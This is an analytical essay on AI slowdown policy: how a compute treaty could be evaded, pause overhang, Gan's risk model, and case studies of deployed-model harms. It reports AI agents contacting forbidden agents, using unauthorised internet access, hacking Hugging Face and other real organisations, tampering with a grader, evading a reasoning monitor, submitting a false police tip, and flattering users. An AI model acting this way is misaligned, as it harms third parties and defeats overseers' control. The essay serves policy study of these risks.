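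Hidden chips could be used to break a strict limit much faster than a looser one. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. A run a hundred times larger would take nearly four months. Inspectors would therefore have little more than a day to find such a cluster before it exceeded the treaty's limit, but months before it could finish a run closer to frontier scale.

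Spreading the chips out would make them harder to find. A violator could put 16 H100s, the most the treaty allows outside monitored sites, in each of 100 buildings. Each group would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so electricity records would be little help. Together the chips would reach the ceiling in about a week if they worked perfectly, though slow internet connections could stretch that to a month or more. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model across several continents in 2024, so training across distant sites works at least on a small scale. All 1,600 chips would have cost about $50 million in 2025, and inspectors would be more likely to catch the buyer than to find the buildings.

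Secret work inside a leading company could undo a limit fastest, because the company already has the chips, the staff and the best models. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.034 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which came out nearly two years apart. At the 2026 rate, it would fall that far again in under three months, so an auditor who visited twice a year could miss the entire drop.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that companies should have to release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research. Secret models would then be less useful, and outsiders would see what the companies had. Mowshowitz fears that the incentives would be too perverse. The rule would give a company in a hurry a new reason to release a dangerous model early.

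Hiding a forbidden training run also requires the staff to keep quiet. A frontier run involves many researchers and engineers, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies have signed a public request for ways to slow down. Some of them would probably report a forbidden run if they had legal protection and a safe way to do so. An engineer in a secret government laboratory, in China or the United States, would risk prison by reporting one, so inspectors there would have to rely much more on finding the chips.

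## Would extra time make AI safer?

Even if inspectors could find every chip and every company kept to the limit, the slowdown would be pointless unless researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer. It could also do harm if it ended with a sudden jump in what AI can do.

### What researchers could have done in 2023

In 2023, Amodei saw no good use for extra time because models couldn't yet act coherently as agents, which gave researchers little chance to learn why AI systems deceive, cheat or hack. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Researchers can look for the cause of that behaviour in training, change it and check whether the behaviour disappears.

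This is a good reason to think that a month of alignment research is worth more now than it was in 2023. But some preparation doesn't need advanced models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate held that year among people who all thought AI was dangerous. One participant, David Manheim, suggested creating an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small models with little scrutiny and check new frontier models for dangerous abilities. Companies would pause only until the agency was ready. An agency needs staff, legal powers and inspectors who understand data centres, and governments could have started on all of these when GPT-4 was the best model.

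Governments have since had more than three years, though, and have built few of these things, so six more months alone would probably have made little difference. Manheim's version might have worked better, because companies that couldn't resume training until the agency existed would have wanted it set up quickly.

In the same debate, Nora Belrose argued that alignment research done before there were interesting AI systems, such as Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, had led the field into dead ends that were worse than nothing. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Astral Codex Ten concludes that some of the theory was useful but that most of Bostrom's practical guesses now look outdated. Bostrom's distinction between the danger of having a powerful AI and the danger of building a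 stronger one is central to a 2026 model of how pauses work.

If stronger models always teach researchers more, as Amodei's reasoning implies, there is always a reason to put off a pause until the next one, and in 2028 someone could argue that the models of 2026 were too simple to teach researchers much. Some participants in the 2023 debate accepted this and favoured a "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI became dangerous, though nobody knows how to recognise that moment in advance.

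### Overhang

A pause on training doesn't stop chip production. Suppose a company's compute doubles every six months, which is about how fast the compute used to train AI models has grown since the early 2010s. After a one-year pause, the company could do a training run with four times as much compute as its largest run before the pause.

| Months since the pause began | Largest run if there were no pause | Largest run with the pause |
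|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 141 | None |
| 6 | 200 | None |
| 9 | 283 | None |
| 12 | 400 | 400 |

Researchers might also keep improving their training methods. At the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall almost threefold during the year. The first model after the pause would then perform like one trained with about 11 times as much compute as the last model before the pause. Without the pause, the company would have reached the same point through several intermediate models and could have corrected faults in each. In this worst case, the pause gains no time and the company loses the chance to learn from those models.

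A company that trained nothing for a year would lose some progress. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). His scenario begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, companies take another 18 months to build AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. If they pause for 12 months at the start, they resume with four times the compute, which Gan assumes doubles the speed of their research. They then need about 11 months to build the more capable AI, so the year's pause delays it by about five months.

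To avoid this, a slowdown has to restrict more than training. Governments could limit how many chips companies buy, or restrict research into better training methods. Requiring companies to use their chips to serve customers during the pause wouldn't be enough, because they could switch the chips back to training afterward.

Alternatively, governments could let chips accumulate during a pause and limit how companies use them afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses half of its compute for capability research. Its total compute quadruples during a year's pause, so an eighth of the new total equals half of the old one. A company held to an eighth would follow its old schedule exactly a year late, with the rest of its compute available for safety research and customers. This seems the most practical option, but inspectors would have difficulty telling safety research from capability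 research. They would also have to enforce the limit just when companies most wanted to catch up.

Overhang may not always be dangerous. Gan finds that even if safety research achieved nothing, an early 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because companies would afterwards spend fewer months running their most dangerous models. But he assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year, while people who worry about overhang think the faster advance is more dangerous.

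### A ceiling on monthly danger

Gan's main question is whether a government can promise two things at once: to keep the danger from AI below a monthly ceiling, and to delay development by no more than its lead over a rival allows. By danger he means the chance, each month, of irreversibly losing control of AI. His formula is:

Monthly danger = (*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of running the current model for a month, *k* is the danger of each unit of added ability, and *v* is how fast abilities are rising. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and the danger halves each time *S* grows by about 0.69. A pause sets *v* to zero, but the current model stays just as dangerous until researchers learn more about safety.

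In the scenario, the final model's danger would be 57 times the ceiling without any safety research, so researchers must halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's compute, so they need at least 17 months. The government can allow 30 months, with 18 for normal development and 12 for delay. If safety research were half as productive, researchers would need at least 34 months, and no rule could both keep the danger under the ceiling and stay within the 30-month limit.

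A useful pause must pass three checks:

1. The danger has not gone above the ceiling before the pause begins.
2. Running the current model during the pause keeps the danger below the ceiling.
3. The pause lasts long enough for its research to keep every later model below the ceiling, but no longer than the lead allows.

In one row of Gan's results, the ceiling on danger for a 12-month pause is 0.15, or about a 14 per cent chance of catastrophe each month. The pause passes all three checks only if it starts between 13.5 and 15.8 months into the 18-month process. If it starts earlier, the research done during the pause can't protect the final models well enough. An immediate pause would have to last 23.5 months. If it starts later, the danger has already passed the ceiling. Starting at month 13.5 works best, cutting the overall probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 32 per cent.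 Under Gan's main ceiling, which is about a third as high, no 12-month pause of this kind passes.

No government would announce that it tolerated a 14 per cent monthly chance of catastrophe. The inputs are also mostly assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the 12-month lead are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the group's guess that strict limits on risk would cut the 75 per cent to 40 per cent. For this row he also assumed that safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and that half of what researchers learn early is no longer useful by the end. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk are much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent.

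The 32 per cent isn't a forecast, but the model is useful for seeing which assumptions Amodei's preference for later research depends on. If early knowledge keeps its value, the pause that reduces risk most starts immediately, even if safety research becomes three times as productive. Waiting helps appreciably only if research gets more productive and early knowledge also loses value, and then the gain is about 3 percentage points. Both conditions plausibly held in 2023, when models had little in common with today's agents. The case for waiting is weaker now if what researchers learn from today's agents will apply to their successors.

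In the model, the benefit of a pause also depends heavily on how companies use their compute during it. In this scenario, a year's pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 12 percentage points if companies use all their compute to serve customers, and by 55 points if they move their capability research compute into safety research. Moving compute from customers to safety research without slowing development lowers the probability by 29 points, more than a pause with no added safety research.

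Amodei's waiting period resembles another of Gan's rules, which requires companies to do their research with older models. This rule lowers the probability by only 7 points, even when it is strict enough to delay development by a year. It adds most of the delay late in the process, when the models in use are most dangerous, and it doesn't move any compute into safety research. Amodei intends companies to use the time for safety work, so his plan could do better, but the waiting period alone doesn't require them to.

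### Is capability outrunning safety research?

The most dramatic sign of faster progress is that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026, as Cotra and Denain found. This doesn't mean that the models' capabilities are improving seven times faster, since overall measures, such as an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, show no matching speedup. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

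The sudden fall in loss may itself have come from an overhang, with better methods and spare compute taking effect together. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to know that an overhang caused the fall, but the timing fits. If it did, the fall is poor evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but fairly good evidence that models can improve suddenly when stalled training resumes.

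METR's work inside Anthropic is more direct evidence about AI speeding up research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI's help. They estimated that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

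Anthropic's acceleration can be explained without assuming that AI helped. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of training later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But METR saw internal data that neither nostalgebraist nor Epoch AI had, so its estimate deserves more weight, even though readers can't check most of the evidence.

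In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It attributed one unusually strong model to more compute and investment. But in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Progress at Google may have changed in the weeks between, or the two statements may be based on different definitions of a speed-up.

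The choice of slowdown depends on what is causing AI progress to accelerate. The acceleration may fade without any new rule if it comes from reasoning training or an overhang, but it may get stronger if it comes from AI's own research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings make it moderately more likely that AI could keep accelerating its own development even with a fixed amount of compute. If it can, a limit on chips would not be enough, and governments would also have to restrict how companies use AI for research.

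These measurements all concern capability, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. AI might be speeding up safety research as much as capability research, in which case safety research needn't fall further behind. The incidents of 2026 show that current safety methods are inadequate, but they don't show whether those methods are improving faster or more slowly than the models.

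### A year or two, or many years

Amodei wants an extra year or two and Lifland wants many years, but their views are partly compatible because Amodei is talking about greatly reducing the risk and Lifland about making it very small. If the risk is 20 per cent and each extra year of research halves it, two years would reduce it to 5 per cent, while getting it down to 0.1 per cent would take almost eight years.

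Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how quickly safety research can progress. Amodei expects a lot from studying current models, while Lifland calls the companies' plans to use AI to accelerate safety research "nebulous". Neither supports his estimate with a measured rate of progress.

In Gan's scenario, the length of the slowdown depends on how productive safety research is. A government that kept companies below the main ceiling by slowing them down would delay development by 12 months if research were as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it were half as productive, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. So Amodei could be right if research is productive, but Lifland could be right if it is only a few times less productive.

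A longer slowdown isn't always safer. If research were a quarter as productive, with the danger at full speed still set at 75 per cent, keeping to the ceiling would raise the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because companies would face less danger each month but run dangerous models for years longer. A rule that reserved a quarter of compute for safety research and cut capability research to about 8 per cent would still lower the probability by about 15 points. Slowing down before models are dangerous and putting the spare compute into safety become even more important if research turns out to be difficult.

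Future models could provide some evidence about who is right. After researchers have spent a year on the faults behind the Hugging Face incident, Amodei's estimate will look more plausible if similar behaviour is much rarer in stronger models, and Lifland's will if it keeps returning in new forms.

### What delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, slowing AI down would cause some people to die who would otherwise have lived.

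Gan estimates a narrower cost, the value of lost AI services. At his assumed productivity, the cheapest plan he finds that keeps both promises has companies use all their compute for safety research for 7.5 months, then follow their original schedule. Customers get no compute during those months and less than their usual share afterwards. They lose about half the value of AI services over two years, but only 4.1 per cent over five. The plan leaves an 8 per cent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed.

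The five-year loss is small because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months and that services become ten times better, so most of the value comes near the end. If growth slowed, the lost months would make up a larger share of the five-year total. His estimate also does not include a value for lives. But a slowdown that left existing products on sale would avoid the most obvious part of this loss.

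About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a pause postponed that by a year, about 6 million people would die sooner than they otherwise would. Human extinction would kill more than 8 billion. By this rough calculation, the pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. The calculation counts only people alive today. It may overstate the deaths from the delay, because new drugs would still need years of trials whenever the AI arrived. Someone who thinks a pause wouldn't reduce the risk at all would consider any deaths from the delay unjustified.

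Delay also prolongs dangers that AI might help people escape. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. But it put the chance of humanity dying out or falling into severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50 per cent, most likely because of engineered diseases. It estimated that these dangers would take a few generations to become critical, so they are a serious objection to a pause of many decades but a minor one to a pause of a year or two.

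## Does studying harms in use catch them in time?

Many people would rather avoid the costs of delay by keeping AI in use and correcting its harms as they appear. For any particular harm, this works if

time to notice + time to correct < time until serious damage that nobody can undo

Since 2025, AI companies have taken anywhere from three days to about seven months just to notice that one of their models was misbehaving.

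### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

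OpenAI watched how users responded over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April, three days after the release, it knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

OpenAI had already studied the update in use before the full release, though, and got the wrong answer. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as we would expect if the fault is flattery. The company had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users were happy.

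OpenAI also probably did not need to release the update to find the fault. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published rules for its models had a section against sycophancy. Yet OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that an update had to pass before launch. Such a test might well have caught the problem. The episode is good evidence that a company can quickly correct an obvious fault in a model on its own servers, but weaker evidence that only real use could have revealed the fault.

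Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if its measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

### Dependence and distress

A flattering chatbot can do slower damage if people come to depend on it. A month before the April update, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial that looked for this, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive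 use. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers had registered their main questions in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

After a month, people who used a voice version of ChatGPT were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed for the same amount of time. This advantage disappeared with heavy use. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day, whether by voice or text, ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

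The last finding is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't randomise how long people used the chatbot. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but some people may have used ChatGPT more because their lives got worse during the month. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. The average participant used it for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to it for hours.

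Still, the results gave OpenAI a reason to check for emotional dependence before launching an update. In May, after the rollback, it admitted that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its launch process.

In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were in serious distress. It estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

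These figures show how many vulnerable people are affected by the way ChatGPT responds, but not how many it harmed. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, so a product this popular will have many users in distress whatever it does. After consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported that its updated model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations. That is a large improvement if OpenAI's own tests are a good guide to real conversations.

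For some families the improvement came too late. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. It introduced parental controls in September, and seven more lawsuits over harm to users followed in November. Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so if his parents are right, the fault was already present in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored.

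Dependence also makes a model harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who felt attached to the old model protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. It didn't retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers have to measure the danger of biological misuse before anyone does serious harm. One way is to test whether AI helps beginners do similar laboratory work with safe materials. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the web, and the other 76 access to only the web. The participants worked without a teacher for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that represented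 steps in producing a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). So the trial provided no evidence that AI helped beginners finish the tasks.

The trial was too small to rule that out, however. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled the odds of success. By the usual formula, a new trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

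Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Sixty-nine per cent of the people with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and the AI group generally got further through each task. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely for beginners using those models.

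AI made a clearer difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The difference between the two studies' results supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that practical skill is a real obstacle to misuse. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

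Results like these go out of date quickly. The trial began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models before it ended on 22 August. Hong and colleagues, who published the results in February 2026, warn that they are not a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. A government that cited the trial in December 2026 as evidence that current models are safe would be relying on tests of models about 18 months old.

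Faster trials would help catch harms in time. The laboratory work took 58 days, just short enough for the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes, but the results took another six months to appear. A company could run a similar trial during the wait if it recruited participants in advance and the researchers analysed the results within a few weeks.

Anthropic added stricter safeguards against biological misuse without waiting for this kind of evidence. It did so when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. The trial is a poor reason to remove those safeguards, since it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

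### Agents acting outside their tasks

The first sign of the Hugging Face incident came two months before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates it to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents it wasn't supposed to contact. An internal team noticed such messages in late May, along with internet access the agents weren't supposed to have. But the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed what they had found, and the tests resumed.

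Agents found a way into Hugging Face's systems on 10 July and had extensive control of them by 12 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). It announced the attack on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, 68 days after the first sign. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

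It took longer to learn how large the attack was. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days, when earlier accounts had suggested one or two. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of three people who spent six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, dates that OpenAI had chosen, according to Greenblatt's own summary of the investigation (2026). So the outside investigators mostly didn't examine the earlier weeks, when OpenAI had missed its best chance to prevent the attack.

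OpenAI locked away the model that was mainly responsible. It also isolated its test environments more strictly and used much more compute to monitor its agents' reasoning and actions.

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. It started on 23 July and had found three by the next day, the earliest from April, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a model taking part in a hacking exercise had broken into a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

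This search missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven test runs, so they were extremely rare, but Anthropic had held the evidence of the fourth for about seven months. It found the first three within a day of starting to look, which suggests that earlier monitoring could have made the delay much shorter.

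Understanding the incidents was harder than finding them. In July Anthropic blamed them mainly on a technical mistake that had left the exercises connected to the internet. It also thought its models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. Anyone who relied on the first explanation would have thought the problem was mostly in how the tests were set up.

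Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When Anthropic recreated the worst case, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is an improvement but still far too high. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst case because the model had written that it was in a simulation.

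On 18 July another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police found out when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The tip had gone to spam, so it did little harm, but a more convincing one might have sent detectives after an innocent person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

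The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and allow independent investigations into the causes of the worst ones. Logs should help companies notice problems sooner. Independent investigations might have led Anthropic to revise its first explanation more quickly, provided the company didn't decide which weeks they could study.

### When research becomes a reason to wait

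Even accurate research won't help if people treat every gap in it as a reason to do nothing. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that industries have often used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues set these statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. The statements are very similar, but that doesn't show that the letter was wrong, because the evidence for a danger is sometimes thin.

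Leaded petrol is an example of a product that stayed on sale while people studied it. Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound made engines run more smoothly, and leaded petrol went on sale in the US in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the compound. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the compound, suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts to investigate.

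The committee had about seven months. It examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that leaded petrol might prove more dangerous if widely used, and wanted the government to keep studying it. Sales resumed that year, but the government didn't follow up.

For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the compound. Kehoe thought critics should have to prove that the compound was harmful. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. The United States began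 to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after sales began. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that exposure to leaded petrol had lowered Americans' IQ by an average of 2.6 points.

A longer pause alone probably wouldn't have prevented the harm from leaded petrol. Ethyl stopped selling tetraethyl lead for about a year, but the committee spent only a few months of that time studying adults, and much of the harm was to children and took years to appear. The research on emotional dependence has similar weaknesses. Fang and colleagues followed adults for four weeks and relied on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. But OpenAI can measure within days how hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, which nobody could do for petrol in 1926.

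Casper and colleagues want governments to get better evidence by requiring companies to produce it. They distinguish rules that limit what a company may do with AI from rules about how it does its work, such as duties to assess risks or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone the first kind. But they think it is a reason to adopt the second kind immediately, because such rules cost companies relatively little and help everyone learn. They list 15 measures, including registering frontier models, monitoring them after release and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 the European Union had nine of these in place and the United States had one. (California has since required incident reports.)

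One reason to make these duties compulsory is that lawyers sometimes advise companies not to record the dangers they know about, because the documents could be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues also point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have been much more open about their recent incidents, but they could become less so if openness started to drive away customers or lead to lawsuits.

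One objection is that information rules are a first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that heavier rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers they were needed. This is a bit too optimistic, since lawmakers can also misread or exaggerate evidence, but it would be odd to keep them ignorant for that reason.

Casper and colleagues criticise, among others, Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 co-authors, who had argued that rules that are hard to reverse should meet a high standard of evidence. They note that five of the 17 had ties to technology companies that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting and monitoring, which the tobacco industry would probably not have done. They also want responses agreed in advance, which would make delay harder,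 and the history of leaded petrol suggests adding a deadline. If the government had promised in 1926 to restrict leaded petrol after ten years unless independent studies had found it safe for children, Ethyl would have had a strong reason to want those studies done.

### Models that the public never uses

Studying harms in use works less well if companies keep their most capable models to themselves. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

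This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but customers, journalists and independent researchers could no longer find a model's faults. It also wouldn't protect outsiders from the model itself. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Companies can still study these models because their staff and automated tests generate enormous numbers of records. Embedded evaluators can also examine some of those records. The public must rely on what a company notices and what it lets the evaluators see and publish. OpenAI's staff saw early signs of trouble in May, but outsiders had no chance to ask about them until after Hugging Face was hacked.

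Independent researchers may also misjudge how capable AI is. In Kapoor and colleagues' first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, which is useful evidence that those agents can't yet do such work. But if the best internal models are as far ahead as Axios reported, AI could be doing much of a company's research before these tests showed that it was able to.

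Rules could reduce this problem if they applied from the day staff start using a model, as Amodei proposes for risk assessments. To close the gap in California's law, incident reports would also have to cover tests.

### Which harms can wait for evidence

Studying a harm in use is more likely to work if the harm is:

- gradual, so that people have time to act between the first signs and serious damage;
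- visible, so that users, victims or monitors notice it and can connect it to AI;
- reversible, so that withdrawing or correcting the AI stops the harm and people can repair most of the damage.

| Harm | Gradual? | Visible? | Reversible? | Is study in use enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Biased hiring software | Yes | Only if someone compares many applicants | Partly | Yes, if companies have to share their records |
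| Emotional dependence | Yes | Poorly | Partly, but not if someone dies | Only with long trials and careful monitoring from the start |
| Agents breaking into other systems | No | Sometimes | Mostly, so far | No |
| A biological attack | No | Often too late | No | No |
| Losing control of a far more capable AI | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | No | No |

These are rough judgements, and some would change for an open-weight model. If the weights had been public, OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn its flattering update from people who had already downloaded it.

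When a harm occurs at a steady rate, noticing it sooner proportionately reduces the number of people harmed. Suppose a fault seriously harms one in a million of a chatbot's 500 million users every day, or 500 people a day. The company would harm 2,500 people if it took five days to correct the fault and about 40,000 if it took 81 days. Even the smaller number is bad, but stopping all AI development would be an excessive response to a fault that the company can correct in a week.

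Faster correction helps much less when most of the damage happens at once. The agents took over much of Hugging Face's systems in about two days, so a company that reviewed its records weekly could easily have missed the attack until it was over. To limit the damage, it would have to isolate its agents before the test and stop them automatically if they misbehaved.

A good safety record is also weak evidence about sudden disasters. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent per flight. Years without an AI-assisted biological attack would be similarly weak evidence that one won't happen, especially if models keep getting more capable.

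Some of these dangers can be addressed without a slowdown. Companies can restrict what their models say about biology, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Better isolation would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic. Slowing down makes the most sense as a way to avoid losing control of AI, because nobody can safely let that happen to study it, and existing safeguards haven't been shown to hold against much more capable models.

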